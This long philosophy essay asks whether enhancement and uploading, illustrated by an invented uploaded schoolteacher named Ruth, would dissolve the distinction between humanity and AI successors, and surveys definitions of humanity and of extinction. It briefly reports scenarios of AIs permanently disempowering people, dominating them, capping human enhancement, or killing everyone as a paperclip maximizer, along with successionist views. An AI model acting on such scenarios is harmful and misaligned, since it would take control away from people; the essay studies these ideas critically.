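# Whether human enhancement and uploading would erase the line between humanity and its AI successors

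## The question and the terms it uses

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise people's abilities above the normal human level, or to give them abilities that people do not normally have. Mind uploading, which nobody can yet do, would go further and run a particular person's mind on a computer. Philosophers usually treat both as individual choices and ask whether the person would benefit and whether she would survive. Both also raise a question about humanity as a whole. If AI systems surpass people, and people respond by enhancing and uploading themselves, their descendants may end up hardly distinguishable from those systems. Whether humanity would then have flourished or died out depends on arguments about personal identity, the ethics of enhancement and what makes human extinction bad.

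Ruth, an invented example, is a retired schoolteacher in a world where AI systems already do most of the research and make most of the large decisions. At seventy she uploads. The upload has her memories, her temper and her plans for the summer, and it goes by her name. In the first years she repairs her memory and speeds up her thinking. Later she adds senses that no animal has, and over four centuries she replaces, piece by piece, the ways of reasoning and feeling she was born with. She no longer remembers her childhood, but she can look it up in an archive she keeps. She works beside an AI that engineers built from scratch, without modeling it on any particular brain. It has the same abilities as Ruth, runs on the same kind of hardware, has the same likes and dislikes, and can read the same archive. An examiner who studied the two as they are today would find no difference. They differ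 only in their histories, and the question is whether humanity survives in Ruth.

Schneider (2008) describes an earlier, closely similar case in *Future Minds*. Her protagonist starts in 2025 with an internet connection in the retina and extra circuitry for working memory, is no longer clearly human by 2060, and by 2600 has become a superintelligence, a mind that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. By then, the only real difference between this person and an AI of standard design is their origin. The protagonist changes through repeated improvements in circuitry, without an upload, until almost the whole person is engineered. Schneider asks from the individual's point of view whether the being of 2600 would still be you.

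In the collective version, everyone does what Ruth did. No biological humans would then remain, though nobody need have been killed. Rueda's *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* describes a slower route to the same outcome, in which genetic changes accumulate until enhanced people can no longer interbreed with unenhanced people and form a new species. People might bring about this kind of extinction deliberately, in the hope of something better. But the end of *Homo sapiens* may not mean the end of humanity. *Human Enhancement*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates a biological sense of "human" from an evaluative one, and philosophers disagree about what has to survive for humanity to survive.

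### Humanity's claim

A moral claim is something that others have a duty to respect. Humanity's claim is the moral claim that humans hold, individually or collectively, to go on existing and developing alongside more capable AI. The distinction between individual and collective matters for Ruth, who might lose her own part in the claim while the humans who never uploaded keep theirs. Or the collective claim might lapse because no humanity is left to hold it, while Ruth keeps an ordinary person's right not to be deleted.

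Two different arrangements would keep humans alive. In a static reserve, AIs keep people safe and provide for them, but people stay roughly as they are now. In open-ended development, human knowledge, culture and abilities keep changing, with no endpoint fixed in advance.

A reserve could be very comfortable. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic, treats something like it as a likely result of the present course of AI development. AIs with even a slight regard for human welfare would give up little by letting people live well on a small fraction of the available matter and computing power, but they would keep the rest. A given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so no one living on that fraction could grow to the level of the strongest AIs. In the comments, a defender of the essay's thesis gives perhaps a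 2 percent chance that humanity obtains a significant part of the reachable universe and a 20 percent chance of extinction, which leaves most of the probability in between. Both figures are hunches and don't come from a model. The scenario is also useful because it shows how a shortage of resources would stop people's development as surely as a law would, even though nobody forbids anything. It is not strictly a static reserve, since people could change a good deal before they reached that limit.

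Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects to even the kindest arrangement of this sort. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky the computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow answers that the pets of kind owners are still pets. The argument comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, without having to answer to the other's interests. On this view, people who depend on the continued goodwill of a superintelligence are unfree however well it treats them, because it could interfere even if it never does.

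That is an objection to the AIs' power, and it would apply equally to AIs that let people develop exactly as they liked but could stop them at any moment. Another complaint is that a reserve is static, because the settlement holds people where they are when they could have gone on to learn and become other things. A person can accept either complaint without the other. Sparrow concludes that the risk of superintelligence gives strong reason to halt the research that might produce it, and does not recommend that humans catch up with the machines.

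### Enhancement, uploads and successors

*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) uses a working definition of enhancement as a technological intervention that improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond the normal, or gives the person a capability that normal, unenhanced humans lack. A tool does neither. A calculator does the multiplication for you without making you better at arithmetic. By this standard, someone who consults a brilliant AI adviser all day may remain unenhanced, whereas Ruth's own functioning has changed. Erler and Müller also cite a motive for going as far as Ruth did, which is the entrepreneur Elon Musk's argument that progress in AI will make humans obsolete unless they merge with it.

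The most important distinction here is the philosopher Nicholas Agar's, between moderate and radical enhancement. Moderate enhancement raises abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement*. Radical enhancement raises them far beyond that, such as by letting someone run a marathon in fifteen minutes or live for a thousand years. Agar accepts some moderate enhancement and rejects the radical kind, but he admits that the boundary between them is vague. Because "currently" sets the standard by today's humans, a long series of small improvements can add up to a radical change. Ruth became radically enhanced at some point in her four centuries, though probably not through any single purchase.

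Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could attain without new technological means. He lists three such capacities, which are healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. He illustrates the idea with a person whose first changes stay within the human range, such as better concentration, easier recall and more warmth towards friends. By their 170th birthday, this person speaks a language that grew out of English and expresses thoughts that unaugmented humans could not think.

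Bostrom's definition of "posthuman" does not require human ancestry, so an AI with sufficiently great intellectual powers would satisfy it. The definition alone would then erase the line between humanity and its successors. It is better to keep the question open by using "posthuman" more narrowly, for a being *descended from humans* whose abilities far exceed any present human's. Ruth is then a posthuman and the AI next to her is not. The dispute is about whether that difference matters morally.

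An upload is a mind run on a computer that reproduces how a particular human brain works. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) argues that people who want to keep pace with AI might have to become uploads, because we would probably have to give up our biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems. He distinguishes several methods of uploading.

- Destructive uploading destroys the original brain in the process, for instance by freezing it, recording it layer by layer and loading the record into a computer model.
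- Gradual uploading replaces the brain a little at a time, perhaps with tiny devices that each learn to simulate one neuron and then take its place.
- Nondestructive uploading makes the computer version and leaves the original brain alive, so that two beings wake up with one past.
- Reconstructive uploading rebuilds a mind from records, such as brain scans, videos, writings and other people's testimony, possibly long after the person has died.

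Ruth's story does not specify which of these she used. The choice greatly affects whether the schoolteacher still exists, but has less effect on what the upload can do afterwards.

An AI successor is an artificial mind that takes over humanity's leading role and is not a continuation of any particular human brain. An AI that learned from human writing still comes from humanity in a loose sense. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts many minds that were never human as part of "the future of humanity", so long as they originate in present human civilization and are not too alien to it.

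Some people would welcome such successors. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* applies the term "AI successionism" to ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), such ideas have gained momentum in recent years, and some adherents oppose any torment or destruction of humans but are open to a digital species taking humanity's place. Vox, in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), called for a new humanism to resist these ideas. Comparing Ruth with the AI makes it hard to say what a successionist and an uploading enthusiast disagree about, though they may think of themselves as opponents because the successionist gives humanity up and the enthusiast wants to carry it forward.

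### The argument that the line dissolves

That difficulty can take the form of an argument in five steps.

1. Humanity has a claim to open-ended development, which a static reserve does not satisfy.
2. Open-ended development includes enhancement and uploading.
3. Carried far enough, enhancement and uploading produce beings who are like AI successors in every present respect.
4. Beings who are alike in every present respect have the same standing, meaning that others owe them the same things.
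5. So either the AI successors share humanity's claim, or the enhanced humans no longer hold it.

Both options are awkward. If the AIs share the claim, it no longer protects humans in particular, and a future containing only AIs might satisfy it as well as a future containing Ruth. If enhanced people lose the claim, then humanity has a right to develop that people lose by making full use of it.

We can accept the claim in step 1 for the sake of argument. Anyone who denies it, or who thinks a comfortable reserve would satisfy it, has no puzzle about Ruth to solve. The remaining steps need testing. A claim to develop might cover science, art and political institutions but not redesigning the mind. Posthumans might never become quite like AIs, if only because they kept traces of their human origins. "Every present respect" also has to include consciousness, which some philosophers think no computer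 can have.

The premise about standing looks the safest of all. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) propose two principles. The first is that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. The second says the same of beings that differ only in how they came into existence. They argue that denying the first principle would be similar to racism, and they compare treating origins as morally important to old beliefs about bloodline and caste. Ruth and the AI differ in origin, so the second principle seems to fit them exactly.

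It may not be enough to support step 4. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use "moral status" to mean counting morally in one's own right. Two people can count equally and still have different claims, as when one has lent the other money. If humanity's claim is like a debt or an inheritance, others could owe different things to beings who are exactly alike today.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, hold that any difference in moral consideration needs a relevant difference to justify it, and that some possible AIs would differ from humans in no relevant way. The word "present" matters a great deal because the properties they allow as relevant are psychological and social ones, past and future as well as present. Social relationships may also count directly. On their view, history can change what one being owes another: they think humans would probably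 owe the AIs they created more than they owe human strangers, much as parents have special duties to their children.

Schwitzgebel and Garza have a further argument, which applies to the earlier part of Ruth's life. Replacing a small piece of a person's brain with an artificial piece that contributes identically to her psychology, and leaves her social relationships unchanged, does not change her rights. Repeating this until nothing natural remains would produce a wholly artificial being with the same rights as the original human. So uploading Ruth in this way would not reduce her standing. The argument does not apply to her later centuries, because an enhanced part does not contribute identically to her psychology.

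### Three questions to keep apart

Ruth's case runs together three questions, and an answer to one of them does not supply the others.

One question is whether an outcome like hers, repeated across the population, would fulfil humanity's claim or extinguish it. The answer depends on what the claim was for. A claim to go on developing might be satisfied even if people develop beyond recognition, or it might require that recognizably human beings remain to enjoy the result.

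Another question is how much psychological continuity a claim to be human requires. Ruth shares almost no direct memories with the schoolteacher, although each year of her life overlapped heavily with the next. Her survival as a person is also distinct from humanity's survival, since either could happen without the other. The schoolteacher may have died on the day of the upload, while humanity continues in the being who took her name, as it has always continued through children who are not their parents. Or Ruth may have lived through everything and no longer be human.

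The last question is whether the AI successors could justly impose a cap, meaning an enforced limit on how far, how fast or in what respects humans may enhance themselves. A cap might be just if unlimited enhancement endangered everyone else, even if enhancement would fulfil humanity's claim. If enhancement would instead bring humanity to an end, it still would not follow that an AI may stop a seventy-year-old woman who understands this and wants to go ahead.

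## What has to survive for humanity to survive

If everyone did what Ruth did, *Homo sapiens* would die out. Whether humanity would die out too depends on what "humanity" means, and philosophers use the word in several senses. Usually the choice makes no difference, since an asteroid that destroyed all complex life next year would end humanity in every sense. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that the hard cases are in the remote past and the far future. It is uncertain whether Neanderthals and australopithecines count as human. The far future might contain no human organisms but billions of uploads, with minds and virtual bodies much like ours. Many people would think that outcome very different from what they normally picture as extinction.

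### The species *Homo sapiens*

Biologists dispute what makes a group of organisms a species, but Rueda finds three elements in most accounts: the members share a line of descent, have similar genomes, and can interbreed. Interbreeding carries the most weight in the standard biological concept of a species. In genealogical terms, *Homo sapiens* is the last living species of the genus *Homo*, which began about 2.5 million years ago. A species is extinct when its last member dies.

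By these criteria, Ruth stops being a member of the species as soon as she is uploaded. The computer model of her brain has no genome, cannot have children with anyone, and was copied from a schoolteacher rather than born. If everyone uploads, humanity ends when the last biological human dies, even if the uploads barely notice.

Gene editing is harder to judge because the criteria lead to different answers. Once enough inherited edits had built up, perhaps including genes from other animals, the edited population would be a new species by the interbreeding test, even though it would descend from humans in an unbroken line. Each generation might still have been able to breed with the one before it, so nobody could name the year the last human was born.

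Ordinary evolution could produce the same result with no catastrophe and no plan. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) writes that the human species could go extinct either by turning into one or more new species or life forms, or by dying out with no meaningful continuation. The dodo left no descendants, while the dinosaurs left birds. Biologists call a species' disappearance into its own descendants pseudoextinction. Its date can be arbitrary, because it may depend on when someone renames a slowly changing population.

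In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns considers the possibility that *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species of *Homo*, probably with greater abilities. She presumes that most people who study threats to humanity's survival would not call this humanity's extinction or consider it especially bad. If she is right, they don't value *Homo sapiens* as such.

If humanity cannot outlast *Homo sapiens*, it is also hard for humanity to have a future that is both long and open to change. Rueda quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan's remark that every species eventually goes extinct. Humanity could therefore continue indefinitely only if somebody kept the gene pool from drifting too far. Science and culture could go on changing, but the human organism would have to stay largely the same.

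### Ending with and without successors

The philosopher Émile Torres has done the most to separate the senses of "extinction", as distinct from those of "humanity", and uses three of them in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023).

- Terminal extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* disappears forever.
- Final extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* disappears forever and leaves no successors.
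- Normative extinction occurs when humans do leave successors, but the successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

If gene-edited posthumans outlive the last ordinary humans, the outcome is terminal but not final extinction. The same is true if engineers build a population of intelligent machines and humans then gradually die out. If those machines behave exactly as people do but experience nothing, the outcome is also normative extinction, at least for anyone who thinks a world without consciousness contains nothing of value.

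Torres's last example is an AI with the badly chosen goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which kills everyone because human bodies contain useful atoms. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction, because in this scheme anything that comes after us, including the AI, counts as a successor. Avoiding final extinction therefore requires very little, and the main question is what a successor ought to be like.

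The vocabulary has not settled. In Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres defines "terminal extinction" as requiring that our species leave no successors, and uses "phyletic extinction" for *Homo sapiens* turning into a new posthuman species. Both versions distinguish extinction with successors from extinction without them, which is the distinction that matters for Ruth. Her world and a world of AIs built from scratch both have successors. Torres describes the machines as a distinct lineage, but that difference does not affect the 2023 classification.

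*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process with whatever death and suffering it involves, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the last deaths would also cut off everything humanity might have gone on to do.

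In Ruth's world, Going Extinct doesn't have to harm anyone, since people chose to upload and perhaps each of them survived it. Any objection therefore has to concern Being Extinct. Parfit's reasoning gives no clear answer about whether that is bad, because somebody still has the future that his second war would have destroyed. Whether humanity still has it depends on how "humanity" is defined. Torres concludes that "I oppose human extinction" means nothing until the speaker explains which sense they mean.

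Torres also makes the political accusation that many of the people who warn loudest about extinction do not ultimately care whether *Homo sapiens* survives, provided the right successors replace it. Some writers do hold this view. The roboticist Hans Moravec described himself as cheerfully concluding that the human race is in its last century, and the philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 for engineering our extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives could use the planet's resources. But a person who defines humanity broadly can believe that it would survive in its uploads and still think that the disappearance of ordinary humans would be a terrible loss.

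### When humans survive and humanity may not

In the dictionary sense, "humanity" means all living human beings taken together. Finneron-Burns starts from this definition and takes "human beings" to mean members of *Homo sapiens*. This collective and the species both end when the last member dies, so humanity survives in the same possible futures whether it is defined as the collective or as the species. Yet humanity seems to be more than its present members, since it remains the same thing as they all die and others replace them.

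She compares humanity to a forest. We can value the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting more sphinxes, but anyone who values a forest has to let new trees grow, because each tree will die. There is no exact number of trees that makes a forest. Connections between the members may matter as well as their number. The philosopher Johann Frick thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be lost if each generation started with no knowledge of the one before.

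Finneron-Burns then describes three futures in which humans exist but humanity has arguably ended. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves only a few people, perhaps one man and one woman. They can feed themselves and reproduce, but they are too few to ever rebuild the population. She thinks nobody who worked to prevent human extinction would take much comfort from hearing that a few happy people survived.

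In one thought experiment, the "Stupid Virus" spreads across the Earth and destroys people's ability to reason. The survivors are still *Homo sapiens*, but they have no complex language and make no art, music or scientific discoveries. Some people think human extinction would be bad mainly because it would prevent further achievements in the sciences, the arts and justice. Finneron-Burns argues that they should find this future no better than extinction, because both would end the achievements they value.

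In the Hell on Earth case, everyone is intelligent, but a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government makes everyone's life wretched. Humanity survives on the dictionary definition, as it does in the Stupid Virus and Last Man Standing cases. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would disagree in all three cases.

The cases are less decisive than they look, because a future can be as bad as extinction without being extinction. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) uses a definition of "existential catastrophe" that includes both human extinction and permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets close to the greatest technological capabilities it could achieve. Finneron-Burns correctly cites Bostrom as agreeing that a small population living miserably would be an existential catastrophe, but his classification allows him to say this while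 holding that humanity still exists. The horror we feel at Last Man Standing is consistent with thinking either that humanity has gone extinct or that it has survived in a terrible state.

Finneron-Burns separates the features that make up humanity from the features that give it value. Frick wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", and she asks whether, in his view, humanity would end when it stopped flourishing or would only stop being worth preserving.

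For flourishing, the second answer is better. If wretchedness ended humanity, people living under a world tyranny would lose whatever claim they held as humanity when they most needed it, and if the tyranny fell after a century, humanity would have to come back from extinction. The loss of reason is different because people whom the virus had permanently changed could not use a claim to open-ended development in knowledge and culture, though they could still suffer and would still deserve care.

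### Defining humanity by what it can do

If reason and culture matter more than the biological species, it is natural to define humanity by them. Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", where "intelligent" can mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He doesn't define it as *Homo sapiens* because he sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species captures what we have reason to value. He thinks that if people changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with present humans, the change need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what they became.

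Under this definition, the Stupid Virus ends humanity but Hell on Earth does not. Last Man Standing probably doesn't either, since the two survivors keep their capacities even though they have no chance to use them. Uploads are intelligent and originate on Earth, so humanity continues in them just as much as it does in AIs that engineers built on Earth from scratch.

Bostrom also writes that closing off every chance of transforming human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. His definition of humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life weakens this as an objection to a static reserve. Suppose AIs keep all the biological humans comfortable and unchanged while they themselves advance science and settle other stars. Earth-originating intelligent life would then be developing very well. If humanity's claim belongs to humanity in Bostrom's sense, the AIs outside the reserve could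 satisfy it while the people inside stayed as they were.

Another problem concerns species that do not descend from humanity. Bostrom mentions that, long after a human extinction, some other animal might evolve intelligence and fill the vacant niche. Such animals would be intelligent life that originated on Earth, yet he describes the niche as one left by "an extinct humanity", and in *The Future of Humanity* he held that the fate of a substitute species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Convergence Analysis' essay *Are existential risks just about humanity* therefore prefers the phrase "humanity or its descendants". Bostrom's wording needs a condition about descent to match his own judgments.

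The philosopher Toby Ord includes such a condition in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future. He explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and argument. He adds that if "we somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", the word "humanity" should include them. A moral agent is a being that can consider what would be right and act on the answer. The words "give rise to" exclude extraterrestrials and anything that might evolve here after we are gone.

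Ord's test does not exclude AIs. An AI that responded to moral reasons would be a new kind of moral agent that humans had given rise to. The paperclip maker would not qualify, because moral argument does not move it. Torres reports a different test, on which successors count as human only if their moral status is comparable to ours. Moral agency and moral status do not always go together. Many people think a mouse matters morally because it can suffer, but it is not a moral agent, and a machine without any experiences might still be able to follow a moral argument.

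In Finneron-Burns's cases, the survivors in Last Man Standing and the victims in Hell on Earth remain moral agents, so humanity survives. With the Stupid Virus, the answer depends on whether humans belong to humanity because they are human or because they can respond to reasons. Ord's explanation of why he focuses on humans suggests that it is because they can respond to reasons.

Humanity can also be defined not as a group of beings but as a set of human achievements and abilities: science, art and culture, reason, and perhaps flourishing and social ties. On this view, humanity ends with the Stupid Virus, and also with Last Man Standing if two people cannot carry on any science or culture. It ends in Hell on Earth only if the definition includes flourishing.

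Achievements alone would not be enough. A library that outlasted its last reader would contain many human achievements, but nobody would say that humanity lived on in it. The abilities have to continue in somebody. The definition puts no limit on who that is, and it needs to require some connection to us. Otherwise, if a distant planet already has its own scientists and composers, the definition would wrongly imply that humanity exists there now and could survive the destruction of the Earth and everyone on it.

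### Human bodies

Finneron-Burns tests the abilities view with a world in which everyone has uploaded into robots or other machines. She treats this together with a version in which the machines are conscious AIs that were never human. The machines reason, make discoveries, create art and have emotions. They don't catch diseases, they feel no physical pain because they have no nerves, and they may have far more leisure than we do. If humanity is a set of abilities, it has survived in this world and is doing better than ever.

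That result challenges the common argument that extinction would be bad because it would prevent a great many worthwhile lives. The machines' lives are better than merely worthwhile, so people who argue this way must explain what, if anything, has gone wrong. Bostrom and Ord can reply that nothing need have gone wrong. Shiller goes further and argues that we should create such a world.

Finneron-Burns rejects the result. She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By her definition, Last Man Standing, the Stupid Virus and Hell on Earth all end humanity, because each removes reason, culture or flourishing. The world of machines also ends it, because there are no human bodies, even though the machines can do everything humans can. She thinks the survival of intelligent life without any humans is no better than human extinction.

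She accepts that she still has to explain why bodies should matter, apart from what people can do with them. Including bodies in the definition of humanity does not answer this, since one can then ask why anyone should care about humanity so defined. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she suggests that even if it makes no difference to the universe which species does these things, it can matter to us that ours does, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

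Kinship only weakly supports a requirement about bodies. Ruth's daughter might feel more kinship with the upload that remembers her birth than with any flesh-and-blood stranger. She would presumably feel none towards the AI at the next desk. Finneron-Burns treats uploads and AIs as one case, and so overlooks the difference that someone in the daughter's position would care about most.

Her definition does bring out a conflict that the others hide. Because humanity is distinct from its individual members, what is good for them can be bad for it. Her own example is climate policy, where people might have to live worse so that humanity can last longer. Universal uploading could be a sharper example, because if her definition is correct and people survive the procedure, each person might gain a longer and better life while together they brought humanity to an end.

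### Why admitting uploads tends to admit AIs

The table compares the definitions across four futures. In each, no unmodified humans remain, and the inhabitants reason, make art, act on moral reasons and live well. The hybrids are people with living brains and bodies who have merged much of their thinking with AI. In "AI alone", only AI successors remain.

| Does humanity survive if it is... | Gene-edited new species | Uploads | Human-AI hybrids | AI alone |
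|---|---|---|---|---|
| the species *Homo sapiens*, or all its living members | No | No | Yes, while they can still breed as humans do | No |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| moral agents, including new kinds that humans give rise to | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| human achievements and abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | No if "human" means *Homo sapiens*; yes if it covers the genus *Homo* | No | Depends on how much of the body is left | No |

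Because the species definition is based on reproduction rather than minds, it gives an odd result for the hybrids. Implants do not change the genes that people pass on, so a population whose thinking is mostly artificial could remain *Homo sapiens*. A population with heavily edited genes could not, even if its minds were familiar.

Every definition in the table that admits uploads also admits AIs. An upload has no human body or genome, so a definition that admits it must rely on something else. The three broad definitions rely on intelligence, moral agency and culture, and an AI could have all of these. Adding a more demanding ability or a typically human emotion would not help, since engineers could give an AI that as well. Requiring a biological body would exclude the AI, but it would also exclude Ruth. A definition that admits her but not the AI must refer to a difference between them,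 and in her case the only difference is their histories.

### Definition by lineage

Defining humanity by lineage, the line of descent that ties later beings to earlier ones, means asking where a being came from instead of what it can do. Paleontologists make a similar distinction when a fossil looks like the return of an extinct group but turns out to be an unrelated animal that evolved the same form. They call it an Elvis taxon, after Elvis impersonators, and don't count the original group as having survived. By the same reasoning, the AI beside Ruth might closely resemble a posthuman and still not be one.

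The analogy is limited because paleontologists sort by descent to reconstruct the history of life, and people who care whether humanity survives need their own reason to do so. Lineage can also be defined more or less broadly. If only birth counts, gene-edited people belong to humanity and uploads do not. If copying and gradual change also count, Ruth belongs because she can be traced step by step to one particular schoolteacher, but the AI does not. If upbringing counts as well, an AI that learned from human writing and human teachers may belong too, much as an adopted child belongs to a family without sharing its ancestry.

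On the middle definition, humanity includes minds that descend from people but not minds that merely learn from them, so it could survive through uploading, as some people hope. But the boundary between the two kinds of mind is unclear, as Chalmers's reconstructive uploading shows, because it builds a mind from the records a person leaves behind. Suppose a laboratory builds one mind from the records of a single woman, another from the combined records of her family, and a third from the writings of millions of strangers. The first looks like an upload, if a doubtful one, and the third looks like an ordinary AI. Yet all three were made from records of human lives by a similar process, and it is hard to say how many people's records a mind can be built from before it no longer descends from those people and has merely learned from them.

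Mogensen argues that what we should count as human depends on why we care about humanity's survival. People who want to conserve something valuable that already exists will look for minds and bodies similar to those of present people. They could accept Ruth in her first years as an upload but reject what she becomes four centuries later. People who care more about the values that will govern the future can let their descendants become very strange, provided they become strange for good reasons. They would look at the history of changes between us and our descendants, especially changes in values, and ask whether each was of a kind we could endorse.

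This approach handles Ruth well, because it can count her as human at the end if she understood the changes she made to herself, but not if somebody altered her values against her will. It also avoids a weakness of a test of lineage alone, which would still count a line of uploads as humanity after small edits had turned them into makers of paperclips. But a test of transitions does not clearly exclude the AI. Humans might pass their values on to it carefully, correct its mistakes and approve of the ways it later came to differ from them. Those transitions could be easier to endorse than some of Ruth's.

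A definition could combine the two requirements by counting as humanity all beings who descend from particular people by birth, copying or gradual change, and who still have reason and culture. This includes the gene-edited species, the uploads, the hybrids and the miserable people in Hell on Earth, but excludes the AI. That exclusion would not by itself make the AI's interests count for less, since membership in humanity and moral status are separate matters. The definition still doesn't explain why copying a person should continue humanity when teaching a new mind everything that person knew does not.

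## Whether a claim to develop includes a claim to become more than human

Ruth's four centuries of self-improvement are relevant to humanity's claim to develop only if that claim covers changes like hers. If it covers only science, art and politics, the argument that enhancement would erase the line between humanity and its AI successors fails at its second step. What the claim covers depends on why people have it.

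### Three grounds for the claim

One ground for a claim to develop is people's welfare. A static reserve is worse for its inhabitants if they could have had better lives by changing. A claim based on welfare covers all enhancements that benefit the person who gets them, however far beyond the human range, but only those. If AIs could make people just as well off by improving their surroundings, people would have no welfare-based claim to improve themselves.

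People also have an interest in shaping their own lives, whether or not they choose well. This interest supports radical enhancement for any competent adult who wants it and harms nobody else, and it equally supports those who refuse it. It gives weaker support to enhancing children, because a parent who edits an embryo is shaping someone else's life.

Human achievement may matter too, apart from its effects on anyone's happiness or freedom. If it is good that people prove theorems and write symphonies, they have reason to want the abilities and years that such work takes. Bostrom asks what Beethoven or Goethe might have become if they were still alive, though he admits they might have grown rigid and grumpy. This is a reason for longer working lives and better thinking, but not for a device that does the work for them. It also concerns what humans achieve collectively, so a thousand enhanced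 mathematicians could keep human mathematics advancing while everyone else stayed as they were.

### Liberty and entitlement

A claim to enhance oneself could be a liberty, which requires others not to interfere, or an entitlement, which requires them to supply the means. If Ruth were entitled to upload, for example, somebody would have to provide the scanner, the hardware and the electricity. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes transhumanists, who favor enhancement technologies, as wanting elements of both. They want individuals to have broad discretion over what they do to themselves, and they want the technologies to be widely available.

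Where AIs control most of the matter and computing power, the liberty alone might be worth very little. But the entitlement is harder to defend. Ruth's freedom directly supports the liberty, but it supports the entitlement only with a further premise about fair shares. Even a right to some share of the world's computing power would only let her use that share for uploading. It wouldn't give her a right to an upload however much computing power it takes.

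Welfare supports an entitlement more directly, but then Ruth's upload competes with other people's needs. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar, who rejects radical enhancement, argues that public money for radical life extension is hard to justify if it slows the search for cures for diseases that kill people now. He also predicts that few healthy and secure people would volunteer for the first trials, so researchers would pay poor and desperate people to take the risks. The reviewer agrees that this would be immoral but considers the prediction speculative. The problem with the trials would disappear if AIs could develop the treatments without experimenting on people.

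The argument about Ruth requires only that people be free to enhance themselves. If nobody may stop them, some of those who can afford it will become like her, even if nobody owes them help.

### The argument that there is no stopping point

One argument that a claim to develop includes radical enhancement starts from changes hardly anyone objects to. Learning to read gives a child abilities that no untaught human has. A vaccine changes the body directly, giving healthy people a resistance they lacked. Editing an embryo's genes might give the same resistance from birth. A brain implant might restore a memory damaged by disease, and a later model might improve it beyond its original level. If surgeons replace enough of the brain with such parts, the result is a gradual upload. Each step resembles the one before it, so anyone who thinks a claim to develop includes literacy seems to have no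 principled place to stop before uploading.

The reasoning has the same form as the paradox of the heap. Removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing enough of them leaves no heap. Childhood likewise has no identifiable last day, but children still differ from adults. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that the two ends of a series are the same.

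Brennan (2023) argues in *Weak transhumanism* that people can recognize telepathy, uploading or running at 100 miles an hour as radical enhancements without knowing exactly where the radical begins. Brennan suggests four signs that an enhancement is radical: it gives someone an ability that is impossible for any unenhanced human, raises a serious debate about moral status, greatly changes the person's physical or cognitive vulnerability, or leaves enhanced and unenhanced people unable to relate to each other. These signs are only a guide, since a drug that let someone jump ten feet straight up would meet the first but would hardly be radical. Literacy and vaccination are clearly moderate enhancements, Ruth in her fourth century is a radical case, and an implant could be either, depending on what it does.

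In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies imagines an endless beach that gets slightly better the farther you walk. It is always worth going a little farther, but people who always do so never sit down and enjoy the beach. Most walkers would pick a spot, knowing that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. So the lack of a natural stopping point doesn't commit anyone to going on forever. But it also doesn't give anyone a reason to stop at the human range in particular. A critic of radical enhancement needs such a reason, because a boundary can be real and still have no moral importance.

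### Agar's case for staying near the human range

Agar opposes radical enhancement, but not enhancement in general. Bronstein (2010) recounts in *Book review* that in 2004 Agar defended parents' freedom to enhance their future children, provided that this enriched the children's life plans. By 2010, in *Humanity's End*, Agar was arguing against radical enhancement on the basis of species-relativism, the view that experiences and ways of living that members of one species are right to value may have no value for members of another.

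*The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) reconstructs his reasoning as follows. People should act in ways that respect their own values. Radical enhancement may turn them into members of another species, whose way of living may lack value by human standards. So people should not pursue radical enhancement.

Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, writes that there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but that given his own values, it would be unwise for him to become either. He illustrates this with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace humans with emotionless "pod people" who are satisfied with their condition. Agar thinks a human would still make a mistake by joining them, even if she knew she would be glad of it afterwards.

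Agar explains what people would lose by borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Chess can bring a player external goods, such as prize money. It also has internal goods, which exist only in the playing, such as the experience of working out a strategy. Suppose a player had an implant with the power of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. She might win more prizes, but she would miss what Kasparov gained by developing his talent over many years.

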